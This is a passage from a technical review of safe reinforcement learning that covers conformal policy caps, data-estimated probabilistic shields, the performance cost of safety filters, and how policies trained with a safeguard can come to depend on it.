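$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\{\pi_t(a \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\}.$$

With $\beta = 3$, the risky action gets $\min(0.7, 0.3) = 0.3$ and the harmless one $\min(0.3, 2.7) = 0.3$. After rescaling, each has a 50% probability, and the failure rate is 5%.

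| Cap β | Probability of the risky action | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 50% | 5% |
| 7 or more | 70% | 7% |

Because of the rescaling, a cap of 3 lets the policy take the risky action five times as often as the trusted policy did. Restoring the trusted policy requires a cap equal to the smallest ratio, which is 1/3 here, so even a cap of 1 is too high.

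Calibration chooses the cap. It starts at the smallest value and works upward, and for each $\beta$ it computes a cautious estimate of risk:

$$\hat R(\beta) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \ell_i + w_{\max} B}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\max}}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss in record $i$ (1 for a failure and 0 otherwise), and $w_i$ is the likelihood ratio between the capped policy and the policy that produced the record. The extra term stands for the next, unseen action and assumes the worst possible loss $B$ and the largest possible weight. The search stops when the estimate exceeds $\alpha$ and keeps the previous cap. Testing every cap on the list and picking the loosest one that looks safe would be biased, because some caps look safe only by luck.

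With a limit of 5% and the 1,000 records above, calibration sets the cap at about 2.5, and the policy takes the risky action 46% of the time. With only 100 records, one of them a failure, the cap is about 1.03, and the policy takes the risky action 26% of the time. The policy therefore takes the risky action more often as evidence accumulates, even though the operator's limit stays the same.

The controller can apply the cap by rejection sampling. It draws an action from the new policy, accepts it with probability $\min\{1, \beta\pi_0/\pi_t\}$, and draws again if it rejects it. With $\beta = 3$ it accepts 43% of risky proposals and every harmless one, so it needs 1.7 draws per action on average. Drawing from the trusted policy instead is more efficient when $\beta$ is small. Neither version has to compute the rescaling factor, which would be impossible for a model that writes long sequences.

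### What the guarantee covers

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the capped policy is at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha, B - \alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the average relative change in $\beta$ when one calibration record replaces another. If $\alpha$ is 5%, $B$ is 1 and swapping a record moves $\beta$ by 1%, the bound is 5.95%. The theorem makes no assumption about how the new policy was trained or what causes failures. It does assume that the trusted policy really meets the limit, that each policy gives some probability to every action the other might take, and that new situations come from the same distribution as before. It also assumes exact weights. After several rounds of improvement these take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

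Like a cost limit, the guarantee holds only on average, so it permits a high risk in one kind of situation. It also fits poorly with machines whose actions determine what they face next, such as a drone that can turn toward a canyon. Engineers could treat a whole flight as one action, but the ratios at each step would then multiply. Ten steps with a ratio of 2 give 1,024, so a few records would dominate the estimate. Laroche and colleagues cite a 2017 result that improvement methods based on such reweighting need exponentially more data as the run gets longer.

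None of the published experiments involve a physical machine. The medical test used a related method from the same paper to set a confidence threshold for individual claims in GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to medical questions, rather than to cap a policy. The share of false claims among those kept stayed at or below every target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives.

The second test was active learning, in which a program chooses the data it will learn from. The researchers declared some records off limits in three datasets, which covered robot arms, aerofoil noise and healthcare use. The capped policy held violations to the 20% target, and its predictions improved as it learned.

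The third test imitated biomolecular design with synthetic scoring functions. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, many of them infeasible. Without a cap, the infeasible share soon passed 80%. The cap controlled this share, and limits above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no cap. An operator who can accept 60% failures is using the cap to avoid wasted trials rather than accidents, so the test is stronger evidence for the calibration than for using the method where failures cause harm.

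### Building a shield from the same record

The drone example showed that the copying rule can increase both return and crashes. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address this by adding a probabilistic shield. The shields described earlier need a model with known probabilities, but this one estimates them from the data, given a list of unsafe states and a map of which transitions are possible.

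Each estimate becomes an interval. If the data contain $N$ examples of an action in a state, the interval extends on each side of the estimate by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_T)}{2N}},$$

where $\delta_T$ is the permitted chance that the true probability lies outside. The shield assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals and blocks any action whose risk reaches a threshold. In the drone's record, the middle route has 1 crash in 38 flights. With $\delta_T = 0.01$, its risk could be as high as 29%, so a threshold of 20% blocks it. The canyon, with two flights, could have any risk up to 100%. Only the detour remains, because it has no exposed cells. After 100 flights on the middle route with three crashes, the upper end would fall to 19% and the shield would allow that route.

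Galesloot and colleagues first apply the shield to the trusted policy, dividing the probability of blocked actions equally among the allowed ones. The copying rule then copies this corrected policy, so they no longer have to assume that the trusted policy is safe, and the drone stops flying through the canyon. With high probability, every action the new policy takes meets the threshold. As with other probabilistic shields, the risk over a whole run can still exceed it.

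They tested the method on four simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs for each setting. It helped most when data were scarce. In a simplified *Pac-Man* with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded results averaged higher than the unshielded results as a whole, at every dataset size. With large datasets, the shielded and unshielded methods reached similar returns. The researchers warn that very sparse data make the intervals so wide that the shield blocks too much.

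### Handing over state by state

Offline methods keep the trusted policy's influence wherever the record is thin. A controller that goes on learning can reduce this influence as it gains experience. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, blend the commands of a safe controller and a learned one:

$$a(s) = \phi(s)\,a_{\text{safe}}(s) + (1 - \phi(s))\,a_{\text{learned}}(s).$$

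The safe controller plans ahead using an approximate model of the system and hard limits on its state. A small network sets the weight $\phi(s)$, which starts near 1 everywhere. Training then adjusts it to maximise estimated return. Frequently visited states influence these updates most, so control shifts to the learned policy there first, while the safe controller keeps control in unfamiliar states.

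The researchers simulated two blood-glucose tasks, a chemical reactor and a pole balanced on a cart. The blended controller never failed in its first 100 training episodes on any task. Soft actor-critic, which learned without a safe controller, failed on average in 19 to 99 of its first 100 episodes, depending on the task. After training, the blended controller earned more reward than the safe controller on all four tasks and more than soft actor-critic on three.

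Blending suits quantities such as an insulin dose, where a value between two safe doses is usually safe too. It suits steering less well, because if one controller would pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, averaging their commands steers the vehicle into it. The weight is also based on estimated return rather than estimated risk, so safety during the handover depends on the learned policy being good by the time it takes control.

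### Inherited faults

The main objection to this approach is that staying close to old behaviour preserves its faults. Tian and colleagues found direct evidence of this in the glucose task. They changed the simulated patient so that the safe controller's model no longer fitted the patient. Moderate differences caused no failures, but in the most extreme cases all of the first 100 episodes failed. They attribute every failure to the safe controller, which was relying on the wrong model. The system recovered only once the learned policy had enough influence to correct the safe controller.

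Staying close to a poor policy also prevents many improvements. In randomly generated tasks where the trusted policy was little better than random, Laroche and colleagues found that ordinary training beat the copying rule in both average return and safety when data were scarce. Almost any change to the trusted policy would have improved it, and the rule blocked many changes.

The objection is most serious after an accident, when the operator has just learned that the trusted policy is not good enough. Suppose the trusted policy takes the risky action 90% of the time, for a failure rate of 9%, and a new policy takes it only 10% of the time, for a rate of 1%. With a limit of 10% and 1,000 typical records, conformal policy control accepts the new policy in full. If the operator responds to the accident by lowering the limit to 5%, the trusted policy fails the first calibration check and the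 procedure falls back on that same policy, so the failure rate is 9% instead of 1%. Prinster and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the trusted policy meets the limit, so an operator has to check that it meets a lower limit before adopting one.

Operators can correct an inherited fault if they have information besides the old policy's choices. Galesloot and colleagues use a list of unsafe states. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, use recorded violations. Their method stays close to the recorded behaviour, but it optimises for return only where it estimates that the policy can satisfy the constraints, and tries to reduce violations elsewhere. Both methods require someone to define what is unsafe, but not to model what causes it. Neither can correct a fault that is missing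 from both the recorded data and the list of unsafe states.

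## Whether restricting actions lowers task performance

Every method described so far keeps a controller from taking some actions it might otherwise take. Researchers disagree about how much this lowers return, partly because they often measure different losses.

### Three sources of lost performance

A safety requirement can lower the return of any controller that obeys it. If the delivery drone may take no risk, it has to fly the detour, which returns 10 points, instead of the short route, which returns 12.8. The drone loses the same 2.8 points whether the operator uses a zero-risk shield, a cost limit of zero, a large enough crash penalty or a shorter list of routes, because all four put it on the same detour.

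Over-blocking is the return lost when a safeguard also forbids actions that meet the requirement. Suppose the operator accepts a 3% risk on each flight, so the best permitted route is the middle one, at 11.4 points. If the shield's model wrongly estimates the risk of an exposed cell as 6%, the shield blocks the middle route too, and the drone loses another 1.4 points.

Learning loss is the difference in return between the best policy the safeguard allows and the policy that training finds. In the earlier masking example, the half-trained drone's return was 10.9 points, about 0.5 below the best possible under its shield.

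The three losses add up to the whole gap:

$$J_{\text{free}} - J_{\text{trained}} = \underbrace{(J_{\text{free}} - J_{\text{rule}})}_{\text{price of the rule}} + \underbrace{(J_{\text{rule}} - J_{\text{allowed}})}_{\text{over-blocking}} + \underbrace{(J_{\text{allowed}} - J_{\text{trained}})}_{\text{learning loss}}$$

Here $J_{\text{free}}$ is the highest return any policy can earn, $J_{\text{rule}}$ is the highest among policies that obey the rule, $J_{\text{allowed}}$ is the highest that the safeguard permits, and $J_{\text{trained}}$ is the return of the trained policy with its safeguard.

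Most experiments do not measure the gap between the best restricted policy and the best unrestricted one. They compare a policy trained with a safeguard to one trained without it, and the unrestricted policy also falls short of the best possible. If the safeguard makes learning easier, the restricted policy can score higher. It cannot beat the best unrestricted policy, because any action the safeguard allows is also available without it. So when a restricted policy earns more of the same reward, the unrestricted training did not find the best policy.

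### The theorem for perfect filters

Oh and colleagues prove that over-blocking and learning loss can both disappear, given a perfect filter and unlimited training. They treat the filter as part of the environment. When the policy proposes action $a$ in state $s$, the filter passes on $\phi(s,a)$, and the policy experiences the result as if it had followed from $a$. This defines a new decision process with the transitions and rewards

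$$P_\phi(s' \mid s, a) = P(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s, \phi(s,a)).$$

A filter is perfect if, in every state of the safe set $\Omega^*$, it always outputs a safe action and never changes a proposal that is already safe.

The first of the theorem's three claims is that training is safe whatever actions the policy outputs, because every episode starts in $\Omega^*$ and each filtered action keeps the system there.

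The second claim is that any algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary decision processes also converges on the filtered one. The filter does not change over time and the rewards remain bounded, so the filtered process is an ordinary decision process. The algorithm's existing convergence proof therefore applies, as long as its other conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold.

The third claim is about performance. The best achievable return from each state of the filtered process satisfies

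$$V(s) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \left\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \right\},$$

where the next state $s'$ depends on $\phi(s,a)$. For the best safe policy in the original process, the equation is

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \right\}.$$

The first condition on the filter ensures that $\phi(s,a)$ is always a safe action, and the second ensures that every safe action equals $\phi(s,a)$ for some $a$. The two equations are therefore the same. Their bounded solution is unique because $\gamma$ is less than 1, so the best return with the filter equals the best return of any safe policy. A policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the filtered process is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy when used with the same filter.

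With a perfect filter, the drone takes the detour whatever the policy proposes, so every policy returns 10 points, the same as the best safe policy. The theorem holds, but the drone still earns 2.8 points less than it would without the rule.

### What the theorem leaves open

Oh and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and performance is not inherent. Krasowski and colleagues write that there is often a trade-off. In their example, a driverless car that drives faster arrives sooner but has more difficulty avoiding collisions. Both statements can be true because Oh and colleagues' theorem compares the filtered policy only with other safe policies, so it does not count the time the car loses by following a safety rule.

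Real filters are also imperfect. If a filter blocks some safe actions, the same argument shows only that training can find the best policy among those the filter allows. If it lets some unsafe actions through, safety is no longer guaranteed. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) apply the theorem to a humanoid robot with 29 joints, using a neural network as the filter. They state that the result is not a guarantee for the deployed controller, because the network only approximates a perfect filter. In a simulated task of walking while avoiding a protected region, the robot kept 97% of its unfiltered return with a safety rate of 99.95%.

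*ProSh*, which gives the policy a budget of expected harm, includes bounds that show how quickly such errors can weaken a guarantee. Let $d$ be the cost limit, $\Delta$ the largest error in the learned risk estimate and $\gamma_c$ the discount on future costs. To be sure that the best permitted return is still within reach, the policy has to start with a budget of $d + 2\Delta$. The proof then limits the expected cost only to

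$$d + 2\Delta + \frac{\Delta}{1 - \gamma_c}.$$

With a limit of 0.03, an error of 0.001 and $\gamma_c = 0.99$, the proof guarantees only that the cost is at most 0.132, more than four times the intended limit. The actual cost may be much lower. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* has a similar result for return, which approaches the best permitted value as the shield's upper estimate of risk approaches the true risk.

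The theorem also does not cover the speed of learning, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work. Its guarantee applies to unlimited training, so experiments are needed to show how restricting actions affects performance after a limited number of steps, such as 100,000.

### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on the two tasks described earlier, in which a wheeled robot reaches a goal among pillars or circles fast inside a walled square. Both come from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. Observations had 72 dimensions in the goal task and 40 in the circle task, far too many to calculate reachability exactly. The researchers therefore trained neural networks to estimate each state's safety value and to act as a fallback policy.

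They built two filters from these networks. The value-based filter overrides the proposed action if the estimated safety value is too low. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the robot can stop safely. This second filter is valid even though the networks are imperfect, because it checks the result of the manoeuvre directly.

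The baselines were soft actor-critic and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which trains under a cost limit. Each method had five runs of 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task.

| Method | Goal: violations | Goal: return | Circle: violations | Circle: return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollout-based filter | None | At least equal to both baselines | None | Highest |
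| Value-based filter | Fewer than both baselines | Nearly the same as rollout | Fewer than both baselines | Similar to soft actor-critic |
| Soft actor-critic | Second most | No higher than with a filter | Most | Below rollout |
| CPO | Most | Much lower, but caught up with longer training | Second most | Very low, still below rollout after longer training |

In the circle task, the safety filter reduced learning loss. A robot without a filter could have driven the same fast circles while staying inside the walls, but soft actor-critic had not found them. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped because an unrestricted robot drives into the walls as it searches for speed. The filter prevented those attempts, so more of the training went into productive driving. The benefit was smaller in the goal task, where the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway.

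Neither task is a good test of how much the rule lowers performance. Soft actor-critic lost all later reward when it broke a rule, so its training already penalized violations heavily. A good test would need a baseline that could gain reward by hitting a pillar.

These results also leave out the training of the filters. The researchers trained the safety networks for 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as they used for each task, and the violation counts cover only the task training. An engineer can reuse the filter for other tasks with the same robot and hazards, which spreads those steps over more tasks, but on a single task the filter would save fewer training steps than it took to train.

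### Shields in grid worlds

In small grid worlds, researchers can compute an exact shield and so largely rule out over-blocking. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports two demonstrations with a delivery drone. In one, a second drone shared the airspace, and the shield was designed to prevent collisions even if that drone tried to cause one. The shielded drone never collided, and it learned to make deliveries in a fraction of the time the unshielded drone needed. The unshielded drone eventually reached a similar reward, so the shield barely affected final performance and mainly helped by removing the hardest part of the learning.

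In the other demonstration, the windy one, the unshielded drone settled on the shortest and narrowest path. The researchers compared it with drones whose shields had a 20-step lookahead and allowed a risk of 0%, 3% or 5%.

| Safeguard | Path learned | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Shortest, close to the buildings | Lower than with the 3% and 5% shields |
| 5% shield | Between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls | Higher |
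| 3% shield | Between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls | Higher |
| 0% shield | All the way around | Lower than with the 3% and 5% shields |

Under the zero-risk shield, the drone loses reward because the long way around takes extra steps, and each step carries a penalty. The 3% and 5% shields blocked only routes that were not worth taking once the collision penalty was counted. The unshielded drone could have flown the same path between the buildings, but did not learn to.

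Part of the shielded drones' advantage may be due to the researchers measuring reward during training, while the policy was still trying random actions. A random action near a building can cause a collision, and only the shielded drones had protection from that. A test of the finished policies without random actions might have shown a smaller gap.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* repeats the comparison in two new grid worlds, with five runs for each setting. In the first, a robot crosses slippery tiles beside lava. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling in. Shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% both led to high reward early in training with few falls. The unshielded policy reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. This task has no penalty for extra steps, so the robot could stay farther from the lava with almost no loss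 of reward, even under the tenfold stricter threshold.

In the second world, a robot had to reach its goal without letting a patrolling opponent catch it. The policy soon learned to do this consistently with a zero-risk shield, but without one its reward stayed low and the opponent kept catching the robot. Unshielded training did worse here than in the two-drone demonstration, where the unshielded policy caught up with the shielded one. The unshielded robot may have needed more training or a better algorithm.

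In this second study, a program generated the shield's model from the same description as the simulated world, so the two were guaranteed to match. On a real machine, the model would be an approximation, and the shield could block more actions than necessary, which could reduce the gain.

### The effect of the training method

Krasowski and colleagues held the set of safe actions fixed and varied how the safeguard kept actions within it. They compared masking, replacement and projection on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a small quadrotor steady in two dimensions. They used four learning algorithms, one of them in two versions, and trained each combination ten times.

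The rule barely lowers performance in such tasks. The reward is highest at the balance point, which lies well inside the safe set, so the best policy does not need to go near the limits. On the pendulum, most combinations scored almost the same with or without a safeguard. The differences were larger on the quadrotor. The table shows the average reward of the finished policies for three of the five algorithm versions, where higher is better. PPO stands for proximal policy optimization, and TD3 is another common algorithm for continuous commands.

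| Algorithm | No safeguard | Replacement by a random safe action | Projection | Masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, continuous commands | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| PPO, fixed list of commands | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |

In the first two rows, the policies without a safeguard had violation rates of about 95% and had largely failed to learn the task, and any safeguard improved on them. In the last row, the policy without a safeguard learned to hover and broke no rules. Replacement made little difference to it, while projection and masking lowered the reward. In this benchmark, how much a safeguard helped therefore depended on how badly the algorithm did without one.

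Replacement did best on average across the algorithms. Krasowski and colleagues say projection did worse because the closest safe action often takes the machine to the edge of the safe set, where fewer actions are safe at the next step. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, the policy has almost no safe actions left to choose from.

Performance also depended heavily on how engineers recorded overrides during training. When the researchers used continuous PPO with replacement and credited the result to the action the machine actually took, the final policy scored −0.43 and the safeguard overrode it on 86% of steps. When they instead penalised the policy for each override, it scored −0.28 and was overridden on 10% of steps. The safeguard and the permitted actions were the same in both cases, so the lower score was due entirely to worse learning. PPO is designed to learn from actions chosen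 by its current policy, and substituted actions are not.

A safeguard can also help when the policy chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained such policies in *Learning When to Act*. Longer waits reduce communication but make the machine harder to stabilise. On three simulated machines, removing the safeguard shortened the average wait by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84 and made control less accurate. A policy trained with a Lagrangian penalty for the same constraint waited 21% to 52% less than the safeguarded policy and still broke the safety limit in some tests.

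### When a safeguard blocks too much

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares filters that assess safety from a compressed representation of camera images, and provides direct evidence of over-blocking. A planning program had to reach a goal without touching a block or a wall. With no filter, it reached most goals, but many episodes ended with it touching one of these obstacles.

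Two of the filters blocked so many safe actions that the planner stopped before reaching most goals. One used the planner's representation of the scene, and the other used a representation trained jointly for planning and safety. A third filter, which used a separate representation trained for safety, prevented most contacts, and the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter. However, more episodes ended at a wall than with the other filters.

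The study also included a reference filter that read the block's position directly from the simulator. With this filter, the planner again reached as many goals as it did without one. The planner therefore lost few or no goals to the rule itself, and it failed under the two strict filters because they rejected actions that the rule allowed. The result covers one environment and one image model, but few other studies separate these two effects as clearly.

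The same filter can also reduce performance much more on one task than on another. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) tests a robot hand that turns objects to target positions without dropping them. For each object, the researchers ran the policy without the filter and with it at five settings of a correction weight. For a knife, a light bulb and a wineglass, the filter prevented many drops with little loss of success. Success fell most for a rubber duck. An average over the objects would have hidden this difference. The study has no exact filter for comparison, so it does not show whether the duck is inherently harder to turn safely or the filter is less accurate for it.

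### What a restricted policy cannot discover

Sceptics argue that a restrictive safeguard keeps the learning program from finding good strategies. Krasowski and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a driverless car's safeguard is so cautious that the car stays at the side of the road forever. Training cannot improve performance if the safeguard blocks every useful action.

A wrong estimate of risk can also become permanent. Suppose the operator accepts a 1% risk and the shield's model estimates a 3% risk in the middle route's exposed cell, when the true risk is 0.3%. The middle route would meet the operator's limit and return 11.9 points, but the shield blocks it. The drone never enters the cell, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the model, and it loses 1.9 points on every flight. An unrestricted drone would collect that evidence by flying through the cell, but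 it would also learn about the dangerous cells by flying through them.

Even a correct safeguard can make good strategies harder to find. With a fixed fallback, the half-trained drone gets little practice on the middle route, which is the better of the two routes open to it. The theorem does not remove this problem, because it assumes the algorithm explores enough with the filter in place.

Unsafe states may also hold useful information. A neural network applies what it learns in one state to similar states, so a crash can improve its estimates for safe states nearby. Krasowski and colleagues accept that unrestricted policies may sometimes learn more about their environment for this reason.

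The sceptics' strongest evidence is on over-blocking, because the image-based filters stopped a planner that could have reached its goals. Their claim that safeguards hinder exploration has less support. In the grid worlds and Safety Gymnasium, safeguards mostly sped up learning. But most of those tasks reward the policy for avoiding the same hazards that the safeguard blocks, so the safeguard removes a difficulty the policy would otherwise face. These results are weaker evidence about tasks in which the best safe strategy runs along the edge of the safe set, where a filter would interrupt much of the useful exploration.

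### What a decisive comparison would measure

A decisive experiment would measure the three losses separately on the same task. In a small model, researchers can calculate the best return with and without the rule. The difference is the loss due to the rule itself, before any training. They can then compare a practical safeguard with an exact one to measure the loss from over-blocking. To measure learning loss, they would train policies with and without the safeguard until neither improved, and plot return against training steps. The step count should include the steps used to build the safeguard, and the final tests should exclude random exploratory actions.

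The choice of task matters as much as the measurements. If the safest route is also nearly the best one, as in most of the tests above, almost any safeguard will appear to reduce performance very little. The comparison also needs tasks like the drone's, where a careful policy has to give up a real advantage.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) proposes a trade-off ratio, which is the safety gained per unit of reward lost relative to an unrestricted policy. For the drone, the middle route and the detour both remove about 2.1 percentage points of crash risk for each point of return lost. The ratio is useful for comparing two safeguards that both lower the reward. It doesn't work when a safeguard raises the reward, as several did here, because the loss is then negative. It also combines all three losses, so an engineer cannot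 use it to decide which one to reduce.

Researchers also need to decide in advance how small a loss in performance to treat as no loss. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) uses a margin of 3 percentage points for a robot arm whose policy turns images and written instructions into movements. The safeguard cut the share of episodes with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%. Task success was 62.9% without it and 61.4% with it. The difference in success was not statistically significant, but the data also could not establish that the two rates were within the 3-point margin.

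To have an 80% chance of passing that equivalence test when the true difference is zero, researchers would need about 4,500 episodes with the safeguard and 4,500 without it, assuming independent episodes and a success rate of about 62%. They could easily miss a loss of a few percent if they relied on the usual evidence that a safeguard does not lower performance, which is five training runs whose curves end at about the same height.

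## Whether a policy comes to depend on its safeguard

A policy that depends on its safeguard frequently proposes unsafe actions, but it can still score well while the safeguard is running because the safeguard replaces those actions before they do harm. What a policy learns from each override during training largely determines whether it becomes dependent.

### Action aliasing

With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the barrier filter described earlier limits a robot 3 metres from a wall to 1 metre per second. Whether the policy proposes 1.5, 3 or 10 metres per second, the robot moves at 1 metre per second and earns the same reward, so training does not favour any of these proposals over the others. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). It affects any filter that replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe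 one.

Many algorithms for continuous commands train a critic, a network that estimates the return from each command, and shift the policy in the direction in which the estimate rises. Suppose the best speed for the robot is 0.8 metres per second and the reward falls with the square of the error. The reward for proposing speed $u$ is then

$$r(u) = -(\min\{u, 1\} - 0.8)^2.$$

Between 0.8 and 1 metre per second, the reward rises as the robot slows down, so the policy learns to slow down. Above 1, the reward is −0.04 whatever speed the policy chooses. An accurate critic has zero slope there, so a policy that starts at 1.5 stays at 1.5. The robot then drives at 1 with the filter on, which is too fast for the task, and at an unsafe 1.5 with it off. So aliasing can lower performance even while the safeguard is running.

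Random exploration during training can teach a policy to propose less safe actions. Suppose a safeguard caps a robot's speed at 1 metre per second, the reward increases with the robot's actual speed, and training adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second to each proposed speed. If the policy's average proposal is exactly 1, half of the noisy proposals fall below the limit, and the robot moves at 0.92 on average. If the average proposal is 1.5, nearly all of them exceed the limit and the robot moves at almost exactly 1, so the policy earns more reward by proposing speeds well above the limit.

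### Safeguarding the environment or the policy

One of the two ways engineers can connect a filter to training is to treat it as part of the environment. The learning algorithm then records the proposed command and what happened next, and needs no information about the filter. The example above uses this arrangement. When the filter turns several proposed commands into the same executed command, which is called aliasing, the critic learns the same value for all of them.

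If they treat the filter as part of the policy, the projection becomes the last layer of the network. The critic then rates only safe commands, so it has no flat region. But training has to work backward through the projection $\Phi$, and for a single command the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dq}{d\theta} = \frac{dq}{d\Phi}\cdot\frac{d\Phi}{du}\cdot\frac{du}{d\theta},$$

where $q$ is the critic's estimate and $\theta$ is a weight in the network. For the robot, $\Phi(u) = 1$ whenever $u$ exceeds 1, so the middle factor is zero and the update vanishes. With several commands at once, only the part of the update perpendicular to the edge of the safe set vanishes, but that is the part that would bring the proposal back inside.

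Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. They also prove that some algorithms, including advantage actor-critic (A2C), make identical updates either way, because their critics estimate the value of states rather than commands. For algorithms whose critics evaluate commands, aliasing does more damage when the filter is part of the policy, because the gradient must then pass through the projection, whose derivative is exactly zero where commands are aliased. When the filter is part of the environment, errors in the learned critic may still leave enough slope to move the policy.

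The experiments support this. They covered four simulated tasks (balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use), with seven training runs per setting. With TD3, whose critic rates commands, treating the filter as part of the environment gave clearly better results than treating it as part of the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the results were close. Several runs with the filter inside the policy never converged.

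### Why override penalties help

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

$$r_{\text{train}} = r - w\,\lVert u - \Phi(u) \rVert^2.$$

With $w = 1$, the robot loses 0.25 points for proposing 1.5 metres per second and 0.01 for proposing 1.1. The critic's estimate is no longer flat above the limit, so training moves the proposal down toward 1. The task reward can then lower it to 0.8.

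A penalty in the reward does not help when the filter is part of the policy, because its effect on the critic would still be multiplied by zero during backpropagation through the projection. Engineers have to route the penalty around the projection, for example by adding the squared correction directly to the policy network's loss. This accounts only for the present override, and it can move a command to the edge of the safe set but no further. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates all future penalties from the unfiltered command. This can train the policy to avoid situations that lead to overrides later, as a penalty in the reward does when the filter is part of the environment.

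With these additions, the best version with the filter inside the policy matched or beat the penalised version with the filter in the environment on all four tasks, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. On the pendulum, large penalty weights could make the environment version much worse. In the obstacle task, where the best safe path runs close to the obstacles, every remedy slightly lowered A2C's return.

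### Switching the safeguard off in 880 policies

The most direct way to test whether a policy depends on its safeguard is to run the same trained policy with and without it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) did this for 880 policies in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, testing each policy 100 times with the safeguard and 100 times without it. They trained ten policies for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, safeguard and training method. Each of the ten had a different random seed, which fixes the network's initial weights and the random events in training.

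The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The craft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The safeguard enforced a speed limit that fell as the craft approached. The table shows average success rates for policies trained with PPO and a Simplex safeguard, which hands control to a backup controller when necessary.

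| Task | How the safeguard judges safety | Override penalty | Success with safeguard | Success without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | Simulates the backup manoeuvre | No | 100% | 100% |
| Docking, 2D | Simulates the backup manoeuvre | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | Simulates the backup manoeuvre | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | Simulates the backup manoeuvre | No | 50% | 44% |
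| Docking, 3D | Simulates the backup manoeuvre | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| Docking, 2D | Uses a predefined safe set | No | 85% | 83% |
| Docking, 2D | Uses a predefined safe set | Yes | 88% | 89% |

In the second row, success fell from 92% to 34% when the researchers switched the safeguard off. Some of the ten policies in that row still did not become dependent, so the outcome depended partly on the random seed. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a safeguard always risks dependence, and that an override penalty reduces that risk.

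A policy can dock successfully without its safeguard and still depend on it to obey the speed limits. Policies trained with the predefined safe set and no penalty docked about as often when the safeguard was off, but they broke a speed limit on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. With a penalty, they did so on about one step in 565. The safeguard did not cause the speeding, because policies trained with neither a safeguard nor a penalty also broke the limits, on about half of their steps. Without a penalty, nothing in the reward taught the policies the speed limits, and the safeguard's overrides concealed this in the runs where it was on.

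The worst dependence came from recording the safeguard's action as if the policy had chosen it. PPO policies trained this way kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the safeguard on, but for only 65 on average without it. In the two-dimensional docking task with the predefined safe set, they never docked with or without the safeguard, and the safeguard overrode them on practically every step.

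Hamilton and colleagues found dependence more often with PPO than with soft actor-critic. The docking results provide little evidence about this difference, because soft actor-critic docked in at most 6% of runs in the two-dimensional task with the predefined safe set, with or without the safeguard.

The study concludes that training is most effective with no safeguard and a penalty for violations. Where training has to be safe, it recommends a safeguard with a penalty for each override. In the docking tasks, however, a policy trained without a safeguard lost at least 0.1 points for each step above the maximum speed, while a policy trained with the override penalty lost only 0.001 points per override. Even 1,000 overrides, one for every step of the longest possible run, would have taken away no more points than a successful docking added. The study left the effect of the penalty's size to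 future work.

### How large a penalty a drone needed

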